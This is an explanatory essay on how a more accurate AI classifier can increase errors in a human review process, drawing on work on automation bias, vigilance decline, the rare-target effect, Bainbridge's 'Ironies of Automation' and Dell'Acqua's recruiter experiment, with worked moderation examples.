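# How accurate AI can degrade the work around it, and how such harms are anticipated and measured

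## How an accurate model can make a process worse

Online platforms moderate posts with both software and people. Suppose software judges every post, and a person then sees the post with the software's verdict and decides whether it stays up. If the platform installs more accurate software, the moderation team may well let fewer mistakes through. But the reviewers may also notice that the new software is seldom wrong, check it less, and miss a larger share of the mistakes it still makes. If their checking drops far enough, the team makes more mistakes than it did with the old software. The same thing can happen wherever someone checks a machine's output, such as when a radiologist reads a flagged scan or a recruiter reads a scored résumé.

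The software in this team is a classifier, a program that sorts each input into one of a few categories (here, "breaks the rules" or "does not"). According to the Trust & Safety Professional Association (TSPA), such models often output a continuous confidence score, and somebody has to choose the threshold at which the platform acts. A reviewer is a person who sees the model's output on a case and can accept or change it. The process is the whole sequence of human and machine steps that produces the decision, but an accuracy score normally describes only the classifier.

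An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute reserves "harm" for "realized negative impacts" and uses "hazard" for the possibility of future harm. By that definition, a wrong decision is an error that may or may not lead to harm. Leaving a threat online for a minute is an error even if nobody reads it, and it becomes a harm when the threat frightens somebody. Harms modelling means setting out whom a system could harm, by what chain of events, how badly and how probably. Microsoft describes its own version as "an informal framework for product teams". "Continuous harms modelling", which is not a standard term, means doing this work before launch and repeating it with evidence from deployment. CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, recommends something similar in its guideline *undertake holistic monitoring of external impacts*, which says that teams should continuously reassess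 AI systems and consider "the entire decision-making process not only the algorithm in isolation".

*The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025) draws on more than 200 recorded incidents and separates harms caused by a model's errors from those caused by failures of human oversight and from "integration harm", in which a system works as intended but its use in a particular setting does damage. Testing the model can reduce its errors but does little to prevent the other two kinds of harm. In one case, a testing company used voice-recognition software to catch cheating on an English exam. The software flagged 97% of recordings over three years. Two members of staff had to agree before a result became invalid, and they still invalidated more than half of the flagged tests, after which the UK government cancelled visas. That software was plainly bad, and somebody could have caught the problem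 by looking at the 97% rate, but there is no such obvious signal when a process gets worse because its model got better.

### The residual error

Four quantities are enough to describe the moderation team. The model error rate, e, is the share of cases the model gets wrong before review. The correction rate, c, is the share of the model's errors that the reviewer corrects. The wrongful override rate, w, is the share of the model's correct outputs that the reviewer changes to a wrong decision. The residual error, R, is the share of cases still wrong after review.

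R follows from the other three. Out of N posts, the classifier gets Ne wrong. Reviewers fix a share c of these, so Ne(1 − c) mistakes survive. The classifier gets the other N(1 − e) posts right, but reviewers spoil a share w of them, which adds N(1 − e)w mistakes. Adding the two and dividing by N gives

R = e(1 − c) + (1 − e)w

This is arithmetic, so it holds whatever the reasons behind c and w. *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning* (2026) applies a similar calculation to an automatic checker of chemical claims, splitting the correction rate into two steps. The checker flags 82% of wrong molecular formulas, and 97% of the flagged ones then come out right. With a starting error rate of 22%, that predicts a final error rate of 0.22 × (1 − 0.82 × 0.97), or about 4.5%, against an observed 4%. In a keep-or-remove decision, anyone who spots the mistake knows the right answer,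 so for moderators c depends almost entirely on noticing mistakes.

The following numbers are invented. A team handles 10,000 posts, and for now its reviewers never change a correct verdict to a wrong one, so w is zero. Classifier A is wrong on 10% of posts, which makes 1,000 errors. The reviewers know it is unreliable, so they check it closely and catch 60% of its errors, leaving 400. The platform then replaces A with classifier B, which is wrong on only 5% of posts and makes 500 errors. The reviewers come to trust B and catch only 15% of its errors, leaving 425. The process now leaves 25 more errors than before, even though the classifier makes half as many. It would leave the same 400 errors as with A if the reviewers' correction rate c satisfied 500(1 − c) = 400, which gives c = 20%. If they catch more than 20% of B's errors, fewer errors remain than with A.

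A fall from 60% to under 20% is steep, and the arithmetic does not show that it is likely. There is evidence that attention does fall. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes automation bias (following automated output against available evidence, or missing what the system did not flag) in medical diagnosis and other settings. *Power Echoes* (2026) cites earlier research that found over-reliance among content moderators. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) summarises an experiment by Dell'Acqua in which recruiters with a better AI read résumés less carefully and did worse than recruiters with a deliberately imperfect one. Only measuring a given process can settle whether attention falls far enough there.

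### When the effect can and cannot occur

If reviewers stop checking and accept everything, c and w are both zero and R equals e. Inattention alone therefore cannot push a process above the error rate of the model it relies on. In the example, B alone leaves 500 errors, while A with attentive reviewers left 400. B is more accurate than A alone but less accurate than A with careful reviewers, so inattention after a switch to B can add up to 100 errors.

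An upgrade that halves the model's errors can therefore be undone in this way only if reviewers were correcting more than half of the old model's errors. Had they caught 45% of A's errors, 550 would have remained, while B would have left at most 500 even with no review. If the new model makes 1/k as many errors as the old one, the old correction rate must have exceeded 1 − 1/k for the reversal to happen. For a model with a fifth of the errors, that rate is 80%. Large gains in accuracy are therefore fairly safe from this reversal, but small ones are much less so, because the threshold is only 20% for an upgrade that removes a fifth of the errors.

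A second condition concerns which errors remain. If B's errors are a subset of A's, w is zero, and reviewers are exactly as likely as before to catch each error, the residual error cannot rise. The correction rate c may still drop, because a better model may remove mainly the easy mistakes. In *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), 2,784 people checked supposedly AI-generated emissions figures against tables from company reports. They caught 82% of spelling errors but only 31% of errors that depended on the definitions in the instructions. If a model stopped making spelling errors, its reviewers' correction rate would fall even if they were as careful as before. A fall in c by itself is therefore weak evidence of complacency. The process can get worse only if reviewers behave differently or the model makes new errors.

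A more accurate model often makes new errors, though. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) trained pairs of classifiers, the first on 200 examples and the second on 5,000. For one simple type of model, the second classifier did better overall at predicting deaths in hospital, but it got right only 40% of the cases the first had got right.

The result also depends heavily on the assumption that w is zero. Reviewers who look less closely at a model's verdicts will overturn fewer of its mistakes, but also fewer of its correct verdicts. If reviewers wrongly override 2% of A's correct verdicts, that adds 180 errors to the 400, for a total of 580. If inattention cuts the rate to 0.5% under B, it adds only about 48 errors to the 425, for a total of about 473. B's process now produces fewer errors than A's, even though reviewers are just as disengaged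 as in the first version of the example, where it produced more. B's total stays below 580 as long as its wrongful override rate is below about 1.6%.

Beck and colleagues measured both rates, calling them "undercorrection" (1 − c) and "overcorrection" (w). They required half of the participants to type in the right figure whenever they marked a suggestion as wrong. The extra work led people to accept more suggestions, so they missed more errors but rejected fewer correct figures. Accuracy was slightly higher with the extra work in the raw comparison, 68% against 66%, but unchanged in the regression. Four of the seven scored suggestions were wrong, an error rate of 57%, which is far higher than a platform would want in a classifier it deployed. Wrongful overrides are possible only when a suggestion is correct, which was 43% of cases in the experiment but would be 95% with a classifier that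 errs on 5% of posts. A given fall in w would therefore add more to accuracy with such a classifier than it did in the experiment.

A single accuracy figure hides how differently AI assistance affects people when the AI is right and when it is wrong. In experiments with more than 1,500 participants, *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020) found that an AI's explanations raised the team's accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong, for very little net gain. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) also split 122 difficult items by whether the model was right. One form of assistance raised people's accuracy by 17.4 percentage points on the items the model got right and by a statistically insignificant 5.3 points on the items it got wrong, which are the ones a platform employs reviewers for.

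Checking less isn't always a mistake, either. *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration* (Qi and Wang, 2026) mathematically models a worker with limited capacity, who trades care on each project against the number of projects completed. A more capable AI always improves joint performance if the worker judges its capability accurately, but if the worker overestimates it, performance can fall over some range as the AI improves. The paper's measure of performance includes the amount of work done, which R leaves out. Moderators who check B less might clear many more posts in a day, and a platform could reasonably accept a few extra errors in exchange.

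Finally, in the example, a person reviews every post. *Learning to Defer in Congested Systems* (2024) describes platforms with too many posts for that, where the model's output determines which ones reviewers see. The formula then applies only to the reviewed posts, which are not a random sample. *Measuring and Improving Model-Moderator Collaboration using Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) scores the model and the moderators as one system, but it assumes moderators are always right, so c is 100% and w is zero. That assumption rules out the effect of reviewers becoming less careful.

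### Worse than what?

"The AI made things worse" can mean that the new process does worse than the old process, the model working alone, or people working alone. These comparisons can give very different answers, as the invented example shows if we also assume that reviewers without any classifier would get 700 posts wrong.

| Arrangement (invented figures, 10,000 posts) | Model errors that survive | Correct verdicts spoiled | Total wrong |
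|---|---|---|---|
| People alone | – | – | 700 |
| Classifier B alone | 500 | 0 | 500 |
| Old process: A with reviewers (c = 60%, w = 2%) | 400 | 180 | 580 |
| New process: B with reviewers (c = 15%, w = 2%) | 425 | 190 | 615 |
| New process: B with reviewers (c = 15%, w = 0.5%) | 425 | 48 | 473 |

In the fourth row, the new process does better than people alone, so the platform could truthfully report that AI has improved moderation. But it does worse than the old process, so the upgrade was a mistake. It also does worse than the classifier alone, because the reviewers fix 75 of B's errors and introduce 190 of their own. Review improves on the model alone only when ec is greater than (1 − e)w, and this condition becomes harder to meet as e shrinks. With B and a correction rate of 15%, reviewers must wrongly override fewer than about 0.8% of correct verdicts for review to help.

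Published results show the same split. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* cites a meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues of 106 experiments, in which people with AI did better than people alone (by about 0.64 standard deviations) but worse than the person or the AI, whichever did better alone (by about 0.23). *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) describes one task from that work on which the AI alone scored 73%, people with the AI 69%, and people alone 55%. Whether that counts as a success depends on whether the baseline is people alone or the AI alone. Neither result shows whether a better model would have helped, which would require comparing an old process with a new one.

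Bansal and colleagues made that comparison with paid participants, who played 150 rounds of a game in which they could accept an AI's advice or work out the answer themselves at a cost. They had to learn from experience where the AI tended to fail. Halfway through, its accuracy rose from 80% to 85%. Teams did better when the update introduced no new kinds of error. When it did introduce them, teams did worse than those whose AI had not been updated, because participants had to relearn when to trust it. The result supports the general claim that a more accurate model can lower a team's performance, but not the specific story about moderators who stop paying attention, because these participants were relying on habits that had worked well with the earlier version.

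### Counting errors and weighing them

R is a rate, so the number of people affected also depends on volume. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) gives the example of a review agency whose applications triple while better screening halves its error rate. As a result, harmful approvals rise by 50%.

Errors also differ in the harm they cause. Under Microsoft's *Types of harm*, teams judge each potential harm by its severity, scale, probability and frequency. An error count covers at most the last two. A moderation system can store some of the missing information. *QUEST* (2021), a simulation of moderation queues, stores each case's view count and severity level alongside the classifier's score.

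In the version of the example where the upgrade helped, total errors fell from 580 to about 473. Suppose that a tenth of the classifier errors that reviewers miss are threats of violence left online, and that the errors reviewers introduce are all removals of harmless posts. The number of threats left online then rises from 40 to between 42 and 43, while all other errors fall by 110. A platform that regards one such threat as worse than 44 ordinary mistakes should conclude that the new process does more harm, despite the lower total.

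## Why people stop checking a reliable machine

The moderation example assumed that reviewers check a better classifier much less closely. Psychologists have studied such lapses since the 1940s, and what people loosely call "complacency" covers at least four effects. Vigilance decline means noticing less as a shift goes on. The rare-target effect means missing errors because they seldom turn up. Automation complacency means checking an automated system less than its reliability warrants. Automation bias, described earlier, means deferring too much to what a system flags or doesn't flag. The differences matter to a platform because a rest break may restore vigilance but won't make errors more common, and a better classifier won't necessarily worsen all four effects.

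### Vigilance decline

During the Second World War, the psychologist Norman Mackworth began studying why radar and sonar operators missed signals towards the end of a shift. In an experiment he published in 1948, people watched a blank clock face for two hours. Its single hand moved in small equal steps, and they had to report its occasional longer jumps. Detections fell by 10 to 15% in the first half hour and then more gradually over the remaining 90 minutes.

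Later research found that sustained watching is stressful and takes a lot of mental effort, which counts against the obvious explanation that people get bored and drowsy. In most vigilance experiments, detections and false alarms fall together. People can still tell a signal from a non-signal about as well as before, but they become less willing to report one. The same change in a moderator would lower both the correction rate c and the wrongful override rate w, so the residual error could rise or fall.

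Mackworth's participants received no advice while they watched the clock, so vigilance decline doesn't depend on trusting a machine. It could affect reviewers of classifier A as much as reviewers of classifier B. Moderation differs from the clock test because reviewers must make a decision about every post, whereas Mackworth's participants had nothing to do until the hand jumped. A better classifier would make moderation more like the clock test if the platform let reviewers watch and step in only when something looked wrong.

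### The rare-target effect

In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), people looked for a tool in cluttered pictures made of overlapping see-through photographs. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% of the pictures did.

When targets are rare, searchers give up sooner. In this experiment, they were much quicker to decide that a picture contained no tool when tools were rare. They also want stronger evidence before they say that they have found something. Some misses are hasty responses from people who did see the target, and searchers can catch these if they are allowed to correct their last answer. All of this can happen to a motivated reviewer, because it doesn't require laziness or trust in a machine.

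How often each kind of target appears also matters. In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs analysed millions of trials from a game in which players search luggage for illegal items. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, 30 of the 78 illegal items appeared less than 0.15% of the time, and players spotted these only 27% of the time, compared with 92% for items that appeared more than 1% of the time. The rare items were different objects from the common ones, so some of the gap may come from how hard each object is to see.

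People can miss a larger share of items when the items are rare and still miss fewer in total. If 50% of 10,000 of the pictures that Wolfe and colleagues used contained a tool, people would miss 350 of the 5,000 tools. If 1% did, they would miss 30 of the 100 tools. In the luggage game, players might miss more of the rarer items in total. If an item appears in 0.15% of 10,000 bags and players miss it 73% of the time, they miss it about 11 times. If an item appears in 1% of the bags and they miss it 8% of the time, they miss it 8 times. These figures apply group averages to items at the edge of each group, so they show only that the higher miss rate for extremely rare items could cancel out a large drop in how often they appear.

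Some of the change in a reviewer's behaviour is also correct. Suppose that each post leaves the reviewer with an impression of how wrong the classifier's verdict looks, and the reviewer overturns the verdict when that impression passes a cut-off. Suppose too that the impressions follow bell curves of equal spread, and that wrong verdicts look worse than correct ones by two standard deviations on average. As errors become rarer, a verdict that looks doubtful is more likely to be correct after all, so the reviewer should raise the cut-off. With the cut-off that leaves the fewest errors,

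c = Φ(1 − L/2) and w = Φ(−1 − L/2), where L = ln((1 − e)/e)

and Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. For classifier A, which is wrong on 10% of posts, this gives a correction rate of 46% and a wrongful override rate of 1.8%. For classifier B, which is wrong on 5%, it gives 32% and 0.7%. The correction rate has dropped by nearly a third although the reviewer is looking just as carefully, and the number of errors left in 10,000 posts falls from about 700 to about 400.

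In this calculation, as long as the classifier is right more often than not and its remaining errors are as easy to spot as the old ones, an upgrade never makes the process worse if the reviewer always uses the best cut-off. The process then gets worse only if the reviewer raises the cut-off too far or looks less carefully, as the searchers did who gave up sooner when tools were rare.

### Automation complacency

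In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had 40 people complete four 30-minute sessions of simulated flight. The participants steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated routine watched for malfunctions, and they had to notice any it missed. For some participants, the routine caught a constant share of malfunctions, either low or high. For the others, the share switched between low and high every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, participants with the constant routine were much worse than the others at detecting the malfunctions it missed.

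When monitoring was the only task, however, people detected failures very well, and the routine's reliability made no difference. Vigilance decline and the rarity of failures do not easily explain this contrast, because both should have impaired detection there too. More plausibly, participants with several tasks gave their attention to steering and fuel and left the malfunctions to the routine.

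The experiment compared constant reliability with changing reliability, and some of the people in the constant condition had a poor routine. It suggests that people stop checking a machine whose performance never seems to change, which could happen with a mediocre classifier as well as a good one. It does not show that people check a better machine less, so it is weaker evidence for the moderation story than it may seem. An upgrade is a change, so reviewers might check classifier B closely in its first weeks and relax later.

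### Automation bias

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people with and without an automated aid in a simulated flight task. Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, gives detailed results. Eighty students flew eight short flights with 100 events that called for a response, such as a gauge entering its red zone. Half the students had an aid that announced events and told them what to do. It failed to announce six events and gave a wrong instruction on another six. The students knew the aid could fail and that their gauges and map were always accurate.

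On average, students with the aid missed 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while students without it missed 0.18. Skitka calls these misses errors of omission. Errors of commission occur when people follow a wrong instruction. Students with the aid followed an average of 3.92 out of six wrong instructions, and almost a quarter of them followed all six, even though the instruments on the same screen showed that the aid was wrong. A person can make this error by not looking at the other instruments, by looking without taking in what they show, or by reading them and deciding to believe the aid.

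In a second experiment, with 144 students, Skitka tried several remedies. Adding a second crew member or putting the word "Verify" next to each instruction had no significant effect on either kind of error. Students who learned beforehand about both kinds of error followed an average of 2.59 wrong instructions out of six, compared with 3.84 after the normal training, but they did not miss significantly fewer unannounced events. The two kinds of error therefore probably have partly different causes. A warning can make people doubt an instruction they have just received, but it doesn't help them know when to look for an event the aid hasn't reported.

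Over all 100 events in the 1999 study, students with the aid responded correctly to 88.67 on average and students without it to 83.68, although the article's abstract stresses that students without the aid were better at monitoring. The aid was wrong on 12 events, an error rate e of 12%. Students responded correctly to 47% of those events, which corresponds to the correction rate c, and failed on about 5.6% of the events that the aid handled correctly, which corresponds to w. The residual error is therefore 11.3%, compared with 12% for someone who always followed the aid. The aid improved the students' results, but their checking added almost nothing to what the aid could do by itself.

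This experiment compared people working with a monitoring aid to people working without one. It shows that people miss things with the aid that they would have noticed without it, but not whether they would miss more with a better aid.

### Does "complacency" explain anything?

Some researchers define complacency as poorer detection of malfunctions under automation than under manual control. By that definition, saying a pilot missed a fault because of complacency only restates that the pilot missed it while the automation was on. An explanation needs a cause that researchers can observe separately from the misses, such as how often the pilot looked at the instruments.

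In 2010, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey argued that complacency and automation bias overlap and that both depend on how people divide their attention. In their view, when people have several tasks at once, they shift attention from the one a machine is handling to the ones only they can do. This explanation predicts that people will miss more of the machine's failures when they have other work than when they don't, which is what Parasuraman and colleagues had found in 1993.

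The results from Skitka's students fit this account less well. If the aid had let them move attention from the gauges to steering, they should have steered better than the students without it, but there was no significant difference. They also reported no less effort. The steering measure may have been too crude to pick up a small gain, or the attention they withdrew from the gauges may not have gone to anything useful.

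It can be right to check a reliable machine rarely. Suppose a machine fails once in 1,000 cases and each check takes a minute. Finding one failure then takes almost 17 hours of checking on average, which is worthwhile if the failure could crash a plane but probably not if it misfiles a holiday photo. Someone who checks as often as they should will still miss failures that fall between checks, so a missed failure is not enough to show complacency. Researchers also have to establish that the person checked less than the machine's reliability and the stakes called for. Parasuraman and colleagues compared people under constant and changing reliability, which shows that one group detected fewer failures than the other but not that it checked too little.

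Human factors is the study of how people work with technical systems. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) argues that the field tends to treat variation in human performance as a liability, although few of its solutions would work without that variation. Someone who shifts attention away from a machine that seldom fails is using the same flexibility that lets them cope with an emergency.

The errors of commission in Skitka's experiment are harder to defend on these grounds. The students could see instruments that they knew to be accurate. Unlike the worker in Qi and Wang's model, they relied on the aid too much while underestimating it. On average, they guessed that it gave the right instruction 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%. Checking did take some attention away from steering, so a few of these errors may have been reasonable. These experiments were not designed to show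 whether people cut their effort on purpose.

### Bainbridge's argument

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge had reached a similar worry by a different route, mostly by reasoning about the jobs that automation leaves behind. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, wrote mainly about industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft. Her argument has four premises:

1. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate. They leave people to watch the machine and to take over when it fails.
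2. People are bad at watching for something that almost never happens.
3. Taking over requires skills that fade without practice, and also a current picture of what the plant is doing. Operators who ran plants by hand would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to build up that picture.
4. People usually have to take over when something has already gone wrong, so they need more skill than normal operation requires.

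The better the automation works, the less prepared people are to take over when it fails. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in operator training.

The second premise matters most for moderators. Bainbridge wrote that even a highly motivated person cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Mackworth reported a real but much smaller loss in 1948, a decline of 10 to 15% for the first half hour. Bainbridge also warned that making operators keep a log does not solve the problem, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. A moderator could tick a box marked "checked" in the same way.

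The third and fourth premises fit moderation less well, because moderators judge posts one at a time and do not have to regain control of a runaway industrial plant. However, their skills may still fade.

Bainbridge also argued that if a plant uses a computer because human judgement is not good enough, the human supervisor has no good basis for deciding which of the computer's decisions to accept. She called this "an impossible task". For moderators checking a classifier, it is only sometimes impossible. A classifier can be more accurate than people on average and still label an obvious joke as a threat, a mistake a person would see at once. The problem is most serious for posts that are as hard for people to judge as for the classifier.

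Her article also gives evidence that people do not always relax around automation. She knew of a plant where managers had to be present at night to stop the operators from switching the process to manual. She also cites a 1980 study by Ephrath in which a computer aid made performance worse because the operators still made the decisions themselves, and checking the computer added to their work. An aid can therefore harm a process when people check it too much as well as too little.

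### What this means for the moderation team

A platform that sees its reviewers miss more errors could separate the four effects by changing one condition at a time.

| Effect | What the platform varies | Result that would point to the effect |
|---|---|---|
| Vigilance decline | Time since the last break | Reviewers catch fewer errors late in a session and recover after a break |
| Rare-target effect | The share of rule-breaking posts, with no verdicts on display | Reviewers miss a larger share of the rule-breaking posts when these are rare |
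| Automation complacency | The amount of other work reviewers do at the same time | Reviewers catch the classifier's errors when checking is their only task but miss them when they are busy |
| Automation bias | Whether reviewers see the classifier's verdict | Reviewers judge a post correctly without the verdict but wrongly when they see a mistaken one |

Of the four, the rare-target effect follows most directly from an upgrade, because a more accurate classifier makes fewer errors. But this only matters if reviewers think of their job as finding those errors. Reviewers who read each post without seeing the verdict are looking for posts that break the rules, and the upgrade does not change how common those are. Rule-breaking posts will usually be rarer among the posts that classifier B has marked as harmless than among those that classifier A marked as harmless. Reviewers who see B's verdict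 therefore have less reason to expect a rule-breaking post among those marked harmless, and may give up sooner.

The rare-target effect is probably too weak to produce the reversal in the invented example on its own. In that example, errors only halve, but the correction rate has to fall from 60% to below 20%. In the experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, targets became fifty times rarer, and people still found 70% of them, down from 93%. Those numbers may not carry over exactly, because searching pictures for tools differs from judging posts. Still, a drop as steep as the one in the example would probably also require another cause, such as reviewers having too much other work or the remaining errors being much harder to spot. The effect is a greater danger for a kind of error that the upgrade almost eliminates, such as threats written in an unusual slang. Reviewers could miss most of those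 while their overall correction rate hardly changed.

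## Reduced effort as a rational choice

Skitka's students may have missed events because their attention slipped, or they may have decided that checking the aid was not worth the effort. Economists usually start by assuming that such choices are deliberate. Effort substitution means that a reviewer puts in less effort because the machine's output makes that effort less rewarding. Unlike an involuntary lapse of attention, it should respond to incentives. A moderator who skims posts because careful reading rarely changes the outcome would presumably read carefully again if mistakes had serious enough consequences for the moderator.

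Stanford HAI's *When the Best AI Isn't Necessarily the Best AI* describes an early version of the argument by the economist Susan Athey and her colleagues. In their theory, a firm may want people to keep the final decision even when the AI would decide better, because authority motivates people to pay attention. Improving the AI can then harm the firm if its staff put in less effort as a result.

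### A reviewer who weighs the cost of looking

Dell'Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, works this out for a recruiter who accepts or rejects job candidates. Each candidate is either good or bad, and a machine gives them a score s between 0 and 1, which tends to be higher for good candidates. The recruiter can decide from the score alone, or spend effort C to examine the candidate and learn whether they are good. A correct decision is worth 1 to the recruiter and a wrong one is worth 0. Effort is measured on the same scale, so C = 0.2 means that examining a candidate takes effort equal to a fifth of the value of a correct decision.

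If the score implies a 90% chance that the candidate is good, hiring without looking carries a 10% risk of a mistake. Looking would remove that risk, a gain of 0.1, but the effort counts as a loss of 0.2, so the recruiter doesn't look. If the chance were 70%, the risk would be 30% and the recruiter would look. In general, the recruiter examines a candidate only when the probability that the candidate is good, given the score, lies between C and 1 − C.

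The machine's precision is a number a. Scores have the probability density as^(a−1) among good candidates and a(1 − s)^(a−1) among bad ones. At a = 1 the score carries no information, and as a grows, good candidates bunch near 1 and bad ones near 0. If half of all candidates are good, a candidate with score s has odds of (s/(1 − s))^(a−1) of being good. The recruiter stops looking when those odds fall below C/(1 − C), which happens when the score is below

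t = 1/(1 + ((1 − C)/C)^(1/(a − 1)))

By symmetry, and also without looking, the recruiter hires everyone who scores above 1 − t. A good candidate scores below t with probability t^a, and a bad candidate scores above 1 − t with the same probability. The recruiter makes no mistakes on the candidates in between, so the share of wrong decisions is t^a. A machine that worked alone and hired everyone who scored above one half would be wrong about a fraction (1/2)^a of candidates. With C = 0.2, the results are as follows.

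| Precision a | Machine alone is wrong | Recruiter examines | Wrong after review | Recruiter's cost per 100 candidates (mistakes plus effort) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 35% | 90% | 1.4% | 19.4 |
| 2.5 | 18% | 39% | 4.3% | 12.1 |
| 6 | 1.6% | 3% | 0.6% | 1.2 |

Replacing the machine at a = 1.5 with the one at a = 2.5 halves the machine's errors but triples the number that survive review, because the correction rate c falls from 96% to 76%. A rate of about 92% would have kept the number of surviving errors unchanged. The recruiter is still better off, since the extra mistakes lower their payoff by about 3 units per 100 candidates while the saved effort raises it by about 10. The upgrade hurts a process owner who cares only about correct decisions, but an owner who also bore the cost of the recruiter's effort, at the same rate, would welcome it.

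This result differs from the best-cut-off calculation for classifiers A and B in the previous section, where an upgrade never made the process worse. The reviewer in that calculation looked at every post with equal care, but here looking takes effort and the reviewer can skip it.

The joint error in this example is highest with a moderately accurate machine, peaking at about 4.4% when the machine alone is wrong on about 20% of candidates. An owner replacing the machine that errs on 35% would reduce the final number of mistakes only if the new one erred on fewer than about 4%. *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (2026) reports a related result from a different mathematical model, in which the loss of human effort can outweigh what an unreliable AI contributes.

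To keep the mathematics in his model simple, Dell'Acqua assumes that examining a candidate always reveals the truth. He expects the basic tension to survive without this assumption. The tension does survive, but the assumption affects which upgrades are harmful. Suppose that looking gives the right answer only 90% of the time and still lowers the recruiter's payoff by 0.2. The recruiter now looks only when the chance that the candidate is good lies between 30% and 70%. The recruiter misjudges 10% of candidates without a machine, about 13.3% with the machine at a = 1.5, and about 10.4% with the machine at a = 2.5. Introducing the weaker machine therefore increases errors, but upgrading it now reduces them.

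Assuming that recruiters examine candidates perfectly also makes distrust harmless, because a recruiter who underrates the machine examines more candidates and so makes fewer mistakes. Real recruiters can make a decision worse by examining a candidate and then overruling the machine when it was right.

### The recruiter experiment

To test the theory, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters through an online freelance platform and had each judge 44 job applications. They had to decide whom to interview for a software job based only on mathematical ability. He built the applications from an international survey that had tested adults' mathematics, so he could check every decision against a test result. Recruiters earned their usual hourly rate, $40.25 on average, plus a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy.

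He randomly gave each recruiter a perfect AI, an AI that was right about 85% of the time, one that was right about 75% of the time, or no AI. The instructions included the AI's accuracy. Both imperfect AIs came from algorithms that about 400 software engineers had written for an earlier study. The 85% AI was the best of these, and the 75% AI combined two median ones, so the weaker AI was not made bad on purpose.

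Everyone judged four applications alone and then eight with their assigned AI, with feedback after each decision. They judged the remaining 32 without feedback. The main analysis covers these 32 evaluations for each of the 162 recruiters who passed an attention check, or 5,184 in total. Recruiters had to click buttons to reveal parts of an application, so the website recorded how much they opened and how long they took. The figures below add his estimated effects to the averages for recruiters without AI.

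| | No AI | 75% AI | 85% AI | Perfect AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct interview decisions | 72.3% | 75.4% | 74.4% | 84.8% |
| Accuracy on a ten-point scale | 7.08 | 7.37 | 7.16 | 7.84 |
| Seconds per application | 20.2 | 30.2 | 18.8 | 18.8 |
| Clicks per application | 8.1 | 8.7 | 8.2 | 8.1 |
| Decisions that followed the AI | – | 53% | 74% | 85% |

Recruiters with either imperfect AI did better on average than those with no AI, although the gain was statistically significant only for the weaker AI. Some retellings get this wrong, including Ethan Mollick's book *Co-Intelligence*, which claims that recruiters with the high-quality AI made worse decisions than those with no AI.

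The weaker AI's advantage over the stronger one depends on the measure. On interview decisions, it is one percentage point, with a p-value of about 0.5, so chance could easily explain it. On the ten-point scale, which combines each decision with the recruiter's stated confidence, the p-value is 0.06, or 0.05 after further adjustments. A recruiter who is right and extremely confident scores 10, and one who is wrong and extremely confident scores 1. Two recruiters who interview the same people can therefore get different scores, and part of the weaker AI's advantage may be that its users had a better sense of when they might be wrong.

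Experienced recruiters account for most of the difference. Among the 72% of recruiters who said they had considerable hiring experience, the weaker AI's lead on the ten-point scale was about 0.23 points, compared with about 0.05 among the rest. The less experienced group contained only 49 people across four conditions, so its estimates are very imprecise. Recruiters with the weaker AI improved between the first and second halves of the main task, but recruiters without AI improved by about as much, so the improvement is weak evidence for the claim in the paper's abstract that recruiters learned to work with the weaker AI.

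The result for time is much stronger. Recruiters with the weaker AI spent about 11 seconds longer on each application than recruiters with the stronger one, a highly significant difference. But they did not open significantly more of the application, so they may have spent the extra time thinking about the same information or puzzling over advice they doubted.

The experiment only partly fits the theory. A recruiter who weighs the effort of reviewing applications should put in the most effort with no AI, less with a weak one and the least with a perfect one. But compared with having no AI, the stronger AI did not significantly reduce the time people spent, while the weaker AI increased it by half. Even people whose AI was right more than 99% of the time saved only about a second and a half per application, which was not statistically significant. The difference between the stronger and weaker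 AI is therefore better explained by the weaker one making recruiters more careful than by the stronger one making them less careful.

### What the recruiters added

Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, compares the recruiters with the AI working alone. Recruiters with the 75% AI were right about 75% of the time, so their changes to its advice made little net difference. Recruiters with the 85% AI were right only 74% of the time and would have gained more than ten percentage points by accepting all of its advice. On this view, the recruiters with the better AI relied on it too little, and Collins concludes that firms should remove people from simple prediction tasks like this one.

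The error rates support the first part of that objection. The stronger AI was wrong on about 15% of applications, and the recruiters using it were wrong on about 25.6%. Even if they corrected none of its errors, they must have wrongly overruled it on at least 10.6% of all applications. These overrides, which the theory leaves out, therefore account for at least two-fifths of the recruiters' mistakes.

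If "following" the AI means making the same choice about whether to interview, the share of decisions that followed it should allow a more exact calculation. That share implies that recruiters corrected about 52% of the stronger AI's errors and about 95% of the weaker AI's. Effort substitution predicts a lower rate with the stronger AI, but 95% is hard to believe, because recruiters without AI got only 72% of applications right and the instructions described the AI's mistakes as close calls. The study may have measured following in some other way. These averages are not a sound basis for estimating how many of the AI's errors each group caught, which is the figure that matters most for the moderation team.

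Collins also points out that the two groups read differently worded instructions. Recruiters were told that the stronger AI had been performing "very well" and made "a few" mistakes, or that the weaker one had been performing "well" and made "some". They may have reacted to this wording rather than the percentages. If so, a firm might keep people alert by describing its AI more modestly, without changing the AI. Collins suspects that the difference in accuracy would not replicate, but is more optimistic that the difference in time would.

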